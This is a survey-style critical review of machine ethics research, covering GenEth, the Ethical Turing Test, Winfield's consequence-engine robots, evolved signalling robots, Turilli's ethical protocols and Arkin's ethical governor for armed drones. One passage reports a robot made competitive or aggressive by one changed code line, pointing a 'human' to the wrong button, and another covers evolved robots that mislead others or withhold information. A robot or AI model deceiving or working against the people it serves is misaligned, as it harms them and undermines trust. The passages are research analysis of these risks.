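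The Andersons believed that Nao was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. They called this work a first demonstration and gave the name EthEl, short for ethical elder care, to a fuller robot they had yet to build. EthEl would charge its battery in the early morning, then go round a care home offering to fetch drinks and carry messages. If a resident in distress asked for a nurse, the duty to prevent harm would override the duty to do good, and the robot would leave its errands to find one. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran a later version of the approach in simulation and on a real robot.

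Commercial robots now do some of this work. Berlinger et al. (2026) report that ElliQ, a companion robot that looks like a desk lamp, keeps track of its user's medicines and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

### GenEth: finding the duties as well

MedEthEx's designers specified which duties mattered and how finely to score them. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011), Anderson and Anderson turned to having a program learn these as well, through a dialogue with ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents the finished tool, a general ethical dilemma analyser that starts with no information about which features, duties or degrees matter in a field.

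An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, and then a series of cases. For each case, she states which action is right, which ethically relevant features are present, and to what degree. From her answers, GenEth infers a duty to maximise any feature that is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, and a duty to minimise any feature that is absent from the right action or present in the wrong one.

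The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist decides that the car should not take over, and names three features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking over and not taking over differ only in autonomy. GenEth starts with a rule so general that it covers every example, then raises the rule's minimum values until it excludes the negative example, which here requires only one condition, on autonomy.

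In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist says that the car should take over, so a rule about autonomy alone gives the wrong answer. GenEth restricts the first clause to actions that are not much worse at keeping the car in its lane, and adds a second clause that favours the action that does this better.

In the third case the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital. The ethicist adds two features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people, but the existing rule already gives the right verdict, to leave the driver alone. In the fourth, a bale of hay lies ahead and a vehicle behind is too close for the driver to brake suddenly. The ethicist needs a wider scale for both harm and collisions, so GenEth extends it from between −1 and 1 to between −2 and 2.

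GenEth also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the scores don't capture. The ethicist then has to add a feature or use a finer scale. Truth-Teller's encoders had to list every relevant reason before the program could start, whereas GenEth can at least show its user that a reason is missing.

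A principle can fit every case entered so far and still be badly wrong about the next one. After six driving cases, one clause of GenEth's principle makes an action preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane, with no other condition. Another makes an action preferable if it is better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose a driver swerves over the line to avoid a pedestrian, and the car would steer back if it took control. Taking control is preferable under the first clause and leaving the driver alone is preferable under the second, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle from so few cases does not cover everything a driving system might do, and they expect more cases to refine it. GenEth can suggest what kind of case to add, but the ethicist still has to supply the case and its verdict.

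### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's principles, the Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test, inspired by the Moral Turing Test of Allen, Varner and Zinser. The judges answer questions about dilemmas themselves rather than trying to tell a machine from a person, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the system's. A majority agreed with the system on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17.

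One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on every question. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions, for a total of 95 out of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also cases on which the Andersons had trained GenEth. Agreement on those shows that an outside ethicist shares the verdict given to the program in training. Only the remaining questions test whether the learned principle extends to new cases, and just two of those were about assisted driving.

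The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx addresses. In 2006 the team had chosen medical ethics partly because its experts agree more than those in other areas of applied ethics. By 2014 the Andersons called this dilemma ethically sensitive and thought autonomous systems were less likely to handle it. They were encouraged by the clearer consensus in the other three domains.

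They also believed they could improve the result by rewording the questions to emphasize the ethical features more. That might remove genuine misunderstandings, but it would also encourage the judges to see each case in terms of the features GenEth already uses. It would then be harder to detect when an ethicist disagrees because she has noticed something else.

### Guarini's neural network

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained an artificial neural network on moral cases without extracting a principle from them. Training adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections until its outputs match the answers supplied with the cases. According to Anderson and Anderson, the network classified acts of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on their motives and consequences. After training, such a network can classify similar new cases, although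 nobody has given it a rule about motives or consequences and it cannot produce one.

Guarini was interested in particularism, the view that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, had suggested that neural networks might help explain how people could judge cases without such principles. If a machine can learn to sort moral cases from examples alone, perhaps people can too.

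Guarini concluded that particularists have some legitimate insights but may underestimate certain kinds of principle. His network could sort cases, but moral thinking also includes revising a verdict. People often do this by looking for a contrast case, which resembles the original in most respects but seems to call for the opposite judgement. Someone who accepts both verdicts needs to explain how the cases differ, which usually means stating something general. GenEth's search for contradictions requires its user to do this, while a network that only classifies cases has no equivalent step.

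*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* adds that Dancy's view struggles to explain why some analogies are closer than others. Closeness seems to depend on the dimensions along which cases resemble one another. People can state some of these dimensions as contributory standards, which count for or against an act without settling the verdict, much like Ross's duties. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) interprets the pattern of similarities inside a trained network as a structure of implicit reasons of this kind, but accepts that the network cannot represent those reasons explicitly or give them to anyone. He suggests that a further process might use the similarities for case-based reasoning.

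The Andersons thought a machine that could not cite a principle would be hard to accept, because people need to be able to ask a robot to justify what it did. They also thought inductive logic programming suited ethics better than statistical methods, because few cases have agreed verdicts.

### Objections to the experts and the numbers

Hooker and Kim question whether ethicists' intuitions should be the standard. An intuition is not an argument, and experiments show that morally irrelevant details can change people's intuitions. The Andersons reply that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges and that there is "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". Hooker and Kim cite a review of research to argue that professionals do no better. But they describe the review as being about whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, so it is weak evidence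 about the quality of those beliefs. The Andersons also offer little evidence that ethicists' judgements are more reliable, and agreement among a few experts with similar training would not show that they are.

The method also leaves out hard cases, since the program can learn only where experts agree. The Andersons regard this as a safeguard because they think no machine should decide a matter on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They also think ethicists are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. GenEth can also show whether two ethicists disagree because they see different ethical features in a case, assign those features different degrees, or weigh them differently.

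Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may be unable to avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice. An advisory program can hand a difficult case back to its user, and a care robot can usually call somebody, but a car that must brake or swerve within a second has no time to do either. The Andersons' restriction therefore works best as a limit on which jobs people should give to machines, and it would exclude some of the jobs engineers most want machines to do.

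Another problem is that people assign the scores by hand. MedEthEx's interface helps by asking the user questions and converting the answers into scores, but someone had to write the questions and decide which answers count as severe harm. Much of the moral judgement goes into deciding whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which the program does not learn to do. Anderson and Anderson treat estimating the scores as a task for other parts of the system, separate from the principle that compares them.

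Hooker and Kim argue that the scores for autonomy are also arbitrary. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which benefits ten thousand shareholders. They say that to condemn this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough with one shareholder. This objection would be decisive against a program that added up scores, but the Andersons' rules use thresholds, so a clause can protect autonomy however large the benefit. MedEthEx's first clause does this for a fully autonomous refusal. However, the Andersons do consider the number of people affected when they score a duty, and their scale stops at 2, so a benefit to ten thousand people may get the same score as a benefit to ten.

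Hooker and Kim propose to derive rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons, in the tradition of Kant. A shopper might steal a watch because she wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would lock the watches up and she could no longer get away with it, so the theft is wrong. To apply this test, a programmer would have to supply an accurate statement of the agent's reasons and a view of what she could rationally believe about everyone else's behaviour, but would not need a panel of ethicists or any scores.

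## Robots that predict or evolve helpful behaviour

The Andersons' programs choose between actions by comparing scores, and people supply most of the numbers used to calculate those scores. Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot that calculates its scores by simulation. Before acting, the robot simulates itself and its surroundings once for each possible action and rates how dangerous the outcome would be. They call the simulator a consequence engine.

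### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explain the design with an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions. The engine simulates each one and scores the danger to the robot and to the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
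|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Low-speed collision |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

The robot then chooses its action by a fixed rule. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it does what is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the person. In this case it moves right and bumps into her, which is worse for the robot than standing still but keeps her out of the hole. Winfield and colleagues note that this resembles Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, but they do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

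The design is top-down in the usual sense, because its makers wrote the rule in advance. But Winfield (2025) reverses the two labels in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* and calls the design bottom-up.

The team tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One, named A after Asimov, had the consequence engine, and another, named H, stood in for the human. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, that A could sense but H could not. The simulation ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in half a second it could try about 30 actions, each up to ten seconds into the future. It then started again from the robots' new positions.

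Each of the working robot's 30 actions was a point that A could move to, and the robot scored these points by distance instead of using the table's scores directly. Points closer to A's own destination scored better, but when the simulation showed H in danger, a stronger term favoured points that brought A closer to H. H had its own obstacle avoidance and turned aside when A got in its way, so the collision in the example did not happen. The experiment therefore tested whether A could predict trouble and intercept H, but hardly tested whether it would accept damage to protect somebody.

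### One robot in danger, then two

On its own, A always steered round the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A left its path, intercepted H and then continued to its destination. Winfield and colleagues report that A succeeded every time, but do not give the number of runs.

They then added a second stand-in, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post that shares the paper's title. In 16 runs A rescued one of the two robots, in three it rescued both, and in 14 it rescued neither.

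In the 14 failures, A had enough time to save one of the two robots. The videos showed it starting towards one, turning almost immediately towards the other, and losing so much time that both reached the hole. The successes depended on luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one of them first, and A set off before it detected danger to the other. In the three best runs, A finished the first rescue quickly enough to make a second.

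### Whether the robot faced a moral dilemma

Winfield and colleagues call this an ethical dilemma, and it does resemble one, since A could not usually save both H and H2. But the dilemma does not explain the 14 failures, because A had no moral reason to prefer one over the other, and saving either was obviously better than saving neither. A person who dithered in the same way would have made a practical mistake, however hard she found the choice.

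The failures arose because the engine restarted its decision every half second and kept no record of what A had been doing. A rescue already under way therefore counted for no more than one that A had not begun, and when two options were nearly equal, a slight change in position could reverse the choice. Restarting less often would have reduced the switching, but each restart also corrected the error that had built up from A's assumption that H would travel in a perfectly straight line.

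Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, attribute the indecision to this lack of memory, but say that making A stick to its first decision would be "just as bad". Sticking to it would probably have been much better in this experiment, because A would have saved one robot in most of the runs where it saved none. Their objection is stronger outside the laboratory, where a robot that never reconsidered might keep heading for somebody who was no longer in danger.

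The team deliberately left out any rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists should write it. That is sensible if a robot has to choose between a child and an adult, but a random choice would be enough for two identical robots. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already described this solution in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing an exact tie chooses at random and then does not hesitate.

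### Asimov's laws on humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, put a consequence engine on Nao, the humanoid robot that the Andersons had used. Simulation theory holds that people think by rehearsing actions and their effects, using the same brain processes they use to perceive and act. The architect in the LIDA example does something similar when she imagines different house plans.

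In the Nao, the simulator belongs to a separate Ethical Layer, which checks the actions that the robot's ordinary controller proposes. A second Nao stands in for the human in an arena with two small tables, one of which counts as dangerous. About once a second, the first robot uses the other's gaze to infer which table that robot is walking to. It then simulates moving to up to five destinations: the two tables and three points along the other robot's path.

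The layer calculates how safe each robot would be from its predicted final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives a safety value of about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50. If an action would leave the "human" with a safety value of 0.75 or less (within about 36 centimetres of the table), that value alone determines how desirable the action is. Otherwise, desirability depends on the robot's own safety and, more heavily, on whether the action obeys an order.

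Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments with the same code, and the robot's behaviour followed the priorities in Asimov's three laws. When nobody else was in danger and there was no order, the robot avoided the dangerous table. When the "human" ordered it to go there, it went. When the "human" walked towards the danger, the robot intercepted it, although this meant approaching the danger too. In the last experiment, the robot had an order to go to the safe table, but it stopped the "human" first and carried out the order afterwards.

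The second Nao, which played the human, was unusually easy to protect. It walked at less than half the first robot's speed, kept to a straight line and stopped whenever the two came within half a metre of each other, as the first robot's model assumed. A person might walk round the robot instead of stopping. Vanderelst and Winfield say modelling people may be the hardest part of the design, but they think simple models could be enough for robots with narrow jobs.

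They also made the Nao change course only when the best option beats the next best by at least 0.2, a margin intended to cope with noise. This should help a robot finish a rescue it has started, but would not help it choose between two equally good rescues, since neither would beat the other by enough. Robohub's *Could we make a moral machine*, an account of a talk by Winfield, describes a video in which a Nao faces two endangered robots and is indecisive but able to save both.

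A separate layer is also easier to check. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had already checked the e-puck robot's choices using formal verification, which tests mathematically whether a program has a stated property. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, they first replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who suffered it. This kind of verification can show that a robot chooses correctly given its predictions, but the predictions may still be wrong.

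Critics object that all these robots are merely safe, or "safety plus". In *Machine Ethics*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, Winfield, Michael and colleagues reply that someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole has acted morally as well as safely. They argue that the intention behind the act makes it moral, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This argument is too broad, because a cash machine that limits withdrawals also embodies good intentions, and Moor classed it as only an implicit ethical agent. They make a stronger case by quoting a moral philosopher who thought the e-puck robot was capable of "attending to one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences, whether or not it could choose the right action overall.

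### One changed line

The next experiment in Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) used the same kind of robot in a guessing game. One of two buttons on the floor earned a reward and the other brought a penalty. The first Nao knew which was which, but the "human" did not. The first Nao could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either one, and it predicted that the "human" would go wherever it pointed.

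The robot again scored each outcome by distance, this time from the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that turned the two robots' scores into a choice.

| Version | What it maximises | If the "human" heads for the right button | If the "human" heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The "human's" score | Does nothing | Points to the right one |
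| Competitive | Its own score | Goes there and blocks the way | Goes to the right one itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the "human's" score | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

Any machine that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will hurt her, and how it ranks those predictions determines whether it helps or hurts. Better predictions make it more capable of both. The aggressive version of the robot relied on the ethical version's model of what the "human" wanted and how far it would trust advice.

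Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways this could go wrong outside the laboratory. A manufacturer might program a robot to exploit its customers, a user or technician might choose bad settings, or a hacker might alter the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, and so would having a robot switch off its ethical rules if a secure server could not authenticate them, but Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that either measure would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that the risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision making into any robot whose failures could be dangerous.

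The experiment supports the general lesson better than this conclusion. A driverless car needs to predict where pedestrians will go whether or not it has an ethical layer, and an attacker could misuse those predictions too. Vanderelst and Winfield answer that explicit ethics concentrates a robot's behaviour in a few rules, so an attacker has less to change. That may be true, but they did not try to corrupt a robot without an ethical layer for comparison. Having only a few rules also makes them easier for an inspector to check.

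In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield recalls that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, a view he no longer held. In July 2025 he wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use, and that there were unlikely to be any for some years.

### Signals that evolved

At the Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, Dario Floreano, Laurent Keller and their colleagues evolved their robots' behaviour. Each robot had a small neural network that turned sensor readings directly into movements, with no rule about helping and no simulator. A string of bits, the robot's genome, set the strengths of the network's connections. The researchers copied the genomes of the most successful robots, with some mixing and random mutation, to make the next generation. They wanted to know how cooperation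 evolves in animals, so these robots are models of evolution more than attempts at moral agents.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved colonies of ten simulated robots for 500 generations, then loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved in the same way. The robots searched an arena for food and had to avoid poison. The food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots could also emit blue light, which others could see. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that signalled where the food was risked losing its own place.

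The researchers varied whether a colony consisted of ten clones or of unrelated robots, and whether selection favoured the best individuals or the best colonies. They repeated each of the four combinations 20 times.

Communication improved foraging in three of the four conditions. With clones and colony-level selection, for example, robots in 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. In the other eight populations, they evolved to light up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they also evolved to avoid blue light.

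Unrelated robots under individual selection instead tended to emit blue light far from the food in all 20 populations, and in 17 of them the others were still attracted to it. These colonies found less food than colonies whose blue lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots at first flashed at random. As robots gathered at the food, most of the blue light came from there, so approaching it helped robots find food. Once that response was common, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by flashing somewhere else. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected under this explanation.

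*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes a later experiment on how robots come to withhold information that they give away by accident. The robots again flashed at random while they evolved to find food. According to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, after some 500 generations about 60 per cent of them never lit up near food, while about 10 per cent lit up there most of the time.

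### Whether the robots learned to lie

In these experiments, each robot's connections stayed the same throughout its life and only the population changed, so the popular account that the robots learned to lie is wrong about learning. "Lie" also poorly describes Mitri and colleagues' main finding, which, as their title indicates, was about suppressing information. A robot that emits no light at the food sends no false signal. The earlier experiment comes closer to lying, since robots flashed in the wrong place and attracted others.

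Floreano and colleagues call that strategy deceptive because the signal draws other robots to the wrong place, to the sender's advantage. A liar also intends somebody to believe something false. The 2007 robots had ten inputs, three outputs and 30 connections between them, and nothing in them represented what another robot believed. The aggressive Nao came closer to lying, because it pointed to the wrong button based on a prediction that the "human" would follow its advice.

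### Sharing and Hamilton's rule

In biology, altruism means behaviour that reduces an individual's own reproductive success and increases another's. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that such behaviour spreads when

rb − c > 0

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely the two are related. If sharing costs a robot one unit and gives the others four, for example, it should spread only where r is above a quarter. This is hard to test on animals because biologists can seldom measure b and c.

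An earlier EPFL experiment tested the idea roughly. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes robots that could each push a small token for their own benefit or help another robot push a large one, which rewarded the whole group equally. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to cooperate on the large ones.

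In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), Waibel, Floreano and Keller could set the costs and benefits exactly. Groups of eight simulated robots pushed food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's network determined whether the robot kept the reward or divided it among the other seven. The researchers ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations of five relatedness levels and five cost-to-benefit ratios.

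Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots still shared about half the time, as they had at the start, though populations varied widely. The rule held even though many mutations had large effects and genes interacted, which violated some of its assumptions. Other conditions favoured the rule. Costs and benefits simply added up, which Waibel and colleagues say is often untrue in nature, and all relatedness came from cloning.

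The robots could not recognise their relatives or remember past encounters. They shared because sharing had helped copies of their genomes survive, under payoffs and family structures that the researchers had chosen. A household robot that evolved in the same way might share with its clones, but it would not tend to help people unless its designers also rewarded that.

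## Ethical protocols: building a principle into a system's specification

The Bristol robots had to work out every half second which action would protect somebody. A designer can sometimes avoid this by specifying a system so that it cannot perform the wrong action. *Ethical protocols design* (Turilli, 2007) proposes a general method for doing so. The resulting systems would be implicit ethical agents in Moor's sense, because the designer does all the moral reasoning before the system runs.

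### People with principles and software without them

In a bank or a hospital, staff and software handle the same records. Laws, codes of conduct and conscience limit what the staff may do with them, but none of these limits the software directly. A program that copies a customer's details to another program is only doing what it was designed to do, even though a clerk who gave the same details to a stranger would be breaking a rule. Turilli's "ethical consistency problem" is how to hold everyone and everything in an organisation to the same principles, so that the organisation as a whole acts consistently with them.

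His main example is identity theft. He cites a US Federal Trade Commission survey, which estimated that 27.3 million Americans were victims between 1997 and 2002, 9.9 million of them in 2002. People give out personal details for ordinary reasons, such as opening an account, and programs then store, copy and exchange this information with few restrictions. The survey figures don't measure how much of the theft began with software that shared data too freely.

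Turilli's solution translates a principle into code in three steps:

1. The designer turns the principle into an *ethical requirement*, a property that every system of a certain kind must keep while it runs.
2. She turns the requirement into an *ethical protocol*, which specifies the operations of one particular system so that they meet the requirement.
3. Programmers refine the protocol into code, together with the rest of the specification.

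The first step is to divide the principle into the kinds of things it concerns, a class of operations, and a constraint on those operations. Copyright, for example, concerns works, their copyright holders and other people. The operations are all the ways of exploiting a work, and the constraint is that only the copyright holder may perform them. This requirement would cover any system that sells creative work. The protocol for a particular music shop might state that only Sergio Mendes can receive the money from his album *Timeless*.

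An ethical protocol constrains software more tightly than the original principle constrains people. A person can break the principle and face the consequences, but under the protocol the system cannot perform an operation unless it meets the principle's condition. Turilli concludes that designers need to analyse a principle carefully before they build it into a protocol.

### Control closure

To express the constraint, Turilli introduces a new tool. The *control closure* of an operation is the set of processes whose state variables the system needs in order to perform it. A process can be a program, a device or a person. A state variable is a value that describes the current condition of a process, such as whether a customer has given consent. For an operation OP, the control closure is written

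CC(OP) = {p₁, p₂, …, pₙ}

The control closure of a process is the union of the closures of all its operations. In one of Turilli's examples, the closure of a written exam contains only the student who sits it. The closure of a lecture contains the teacher and all the students, because the students listen and ask questions.

Turilli then classifies operations by how widely the processes share control.

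| Type of operation | Condition | Example with four people |
|---|---|---|
| Fully distributed | Its closure has one member, and the closure of every process contains that process | Each sits an exam alone |
| Fully centralised | Its closure, and the closure of every process, contains all the processes | A teacher and three students hold a class |
| Partly decentralised | Its closure has at least two members but not all of them | They cycle in two separate pairs |

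Turilli uses "centralised" for an operation that depends on everybody, whereas most people would use it for an office where one manager decided everything.

The closure also depends on how finely the designer describes the system. A robotic hospital pharmacy can be described as one process that turns boxes of medicine into prescriptions, or as five that unpack, refrigerate, label, record and dispense. Two designers could therefore give the same machine different closures. Both closures might omit a person the machine affects, if neither designer included her in the description.

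### From privacy to a requirement

Turilli applies the method to a principle he calls generalised informational privacy, a person's right not to have her data used to extract information without her consent.

The principle protects information rather than data because a person can have access to one without the other. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message has the data but cannot learn what it says without the key. A person can also learn information without accessing the data that records it. Suppose a medical database contains three statements: that a patient has either asthma or heart disease, that she does not have asthma, and that she has heart disease. Anyone who reads the first two can infer the third without opening it.

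Let O be the owner of a set of data, and let OP₁ to OPₙ be the operations that take those data as input and return the information in them. Turilli's first requirement, ER1, is that

O ∈ CC(OPᵢ) for every operation OPᵢ

Every operation that extracts information from a person's data must depend on some state of the data's owner. For example, a customer might have a variable called "consent", and a program could extract information from her data only when that variable was set to 1.

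The second requirement, ER2, is weaker because it applies only to operations that extract *relevant* information. Under ER2, a supermarket would need a customer's consent to extract her identity from a loyalty card, but could study her shopping habits without asking. ER2 is more practical for a business, but somebody has to decide what is relevant. A list of purchases can reveal a pregnancy or an illness, so much of the moral disagreement about loyalty cards would be about which information counts as relevant.

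Both requirements cover only operations on the owner's data. A program that worked out a patient's inherited disease from her relatives' records would need their consent but not hers. Turilli wants his definition to identify cases in which somebody infringes a person's privacy without accessing her data, but his requirements seem to miss this one.

### Three designs for a camera phone

Turilli derives a protocol for a camera phone, treating the person photographed as the owner of the information in the picture. Her privacy is respected only if the control closure of the picture-taking operation includes her. He compares three designs.

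| Design | What happens when the user presses the button | Control closure | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shutter | The phone saves a picture | {phone, user} | No |
| Audible shutter | The phone makes a noise and saves a picture | {phone, user} | No |
| Permission | The phone contacts the subject's device and saves a picture only if the device is set to "allow" | {phone, user, subject} | Yes |

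The audible shutter gives the subject no control over whether the phone takes and saves her picture, although it looks like a privacy protection. Turilli reports that phones sold in Korea and Japan had to make such a noise. The subject can object or ask the user to delete the picture, but the control closure is the same as for a silent phone. Only the third design requires her permission.

That design resembles Iceberg Systems' 2003 proposal for disabling camera phones in protected areas. Turilli says that his example is not a blueprint for a real phone. He did not build one, and his paper reports no experiment in which designers tried the method or anyone compared the results with ordinary software. The evidence for the method is that it sorts three simple designs sensibly.

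### Dependence is not consent

The method would not rule out a fourth design, in which the phone contacts the subject's device and saves a picture only if she has *refused*. This design has the same control closure as the third, {phone, user, subject}, so it meets the requirement even though it violates the wishes of everyone it photographs.

Turilli's formal requirement ensures only that the operation depends on the subject's state, but consent requires that the operation happen only if she agrees. His third protocol includes this condition, but the formal requirement does not. Adding the condition to the requirement would fix the problem, because a phone could then save a picture of O only when consent(O) = 1. The subject would then automatically be in the closure. Control closure would still be useful as a quick check, because a design that leaves the subject out cannot make the operation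 depend on her consent.

The same gap leads Turilli to interpret an empty closure in two contradictory ways. He first says that an operation has an empty closure when it depends on nobody's state, because it uses constants or outside inputs. Later he translates the principle that nobody has the right to kill by giving every killing operation an empty closure, which he says imposes a precondition that is always false. But a precondition that is always true also depends on nobody's state, so a programmer who received only the closure could not tell whether the system should never perform the operation or could perform it at any time.

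On the street, many subjects would not have a suitable device, and Turilli does not say what the phone should do about them. If it treats no reply as permission, it will photograph people who never consented, but if it treats no reply as refusal, nobody can photograph a crowd until everyone in it carries a device. The phone would also have to identify everybody in the frame, and one person's refusal could block a picture that all the others wanted.

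A device setting is weak evidence of consent, because it may be a factory default or an employer's choice. MedEthEx at least distinguished patients who refused treatment freely from those who refused while confused or under pressure.

Emergencies raise the opposite problem, because sometimes the phone ought to take the picture without consent. Turilli mentions that police arrested men after somebody filmed them attacking another man in the street. If the camera had followed his third protocol, the attackers could have set their devices to refuse consent. A designer can write an exception for crimes, but the phone would then have to recognise a crime, and the designer would have to think of every other exception in advance. In his conclusion, Turilli leaves open which principles designers should build into machines and which they should leave to people's good will.

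The Andersons included Turilli's paper in their 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*. By then he had carried out two exploratory case studies of how software developers and users understand ethics and deal with ethical requirements in their work. The announcement of a talk, *Ethics and the practice of software design* (2009), describes one study with the core developers of VOTES, a project on clinical trials and epidemiological studies, and another with a medical research team. It gives no findings. The studies concerned existing practice, so they would not have tested whether control closure helps people write better software.

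### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also treated ethical principles as conditions that a machine must meet before it acts, but he worked on armed robots. In 2009 his group described a prototype *ethical governor*, which checks every lethal action a robot's controller proposes before the robot can carry it out. The name comes from the governor James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits.

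The governor first turns information from sensors and the mission plan into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark." It compares these with prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies, or if no rule of engagement obliges the robot to fire. If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings. It blocks the attack if even that harm would be too great for a target of that importance.

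Arkin's group tried the governor on a simulated drone whose controller attacked every enemy target it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die.

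The designers chose the cases for these demonstrations and used invented figures for the weapons and for how much harm was acceptable. The demonstrations show that the governor can apply its rules to a correct description of the scene. They do not test whether a real drone could produce such a description, and Arkin's group called accurate identification of targets a major assumption of the research. The taxi case also shows that the governor does more than enforce prohibitions. Once an attack is lawful, the governor limits civilian deaths using a table that weighs military importance against civilian harm. The officers or engineers who fill in that table make the moral judgement about how many deaths are too many.

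In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues reuse the convoy example to illustrate a later scheme for scoring how ready a weapon is for legal and ethical use. On the legal scale, 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it meets the minimum standard defined by a military lawyer. Letters record abilities that go beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing harm to civilians. Testers would simulate many variants of each mission, which would provide much stronger evidence than two scenarios. The paper reports no scores for any weapon.

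### When every option breaks a rule

The phone and the drone can always fall back on doing nothing, by not saving the picture or not firing. An aircraft whose brakes have failed has no such fallback, because it will keep rolling whatever its software forbids.

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore depart from Turilli and Arkin and treat ethical principles as soft constraints, which an agent may violate when it has no better option. Their agent controls an unmanned civilian aircraft. In normal conditions it follows plans that its programmers have already checked against the rules of the air. If no plan is available, or the current one is failing, it gets new ones from a planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent chooses among the plans.

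In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are lights on both sides, and a staff member has wandered onto the ground to the right. The concerns are ranked from 1 (least serious) to 4.

| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft; collision with runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft; collision with a person | 1, 3 |
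| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent compares the plans by their most serious concerns and considers less serious ones only to break a tie. It therefore turns left, which is clearly the right answer. If each concern had been a precondition, Turilli's method would have ruled out all three plans, and the aircraft would have carried straight on, which is the worst of the three.

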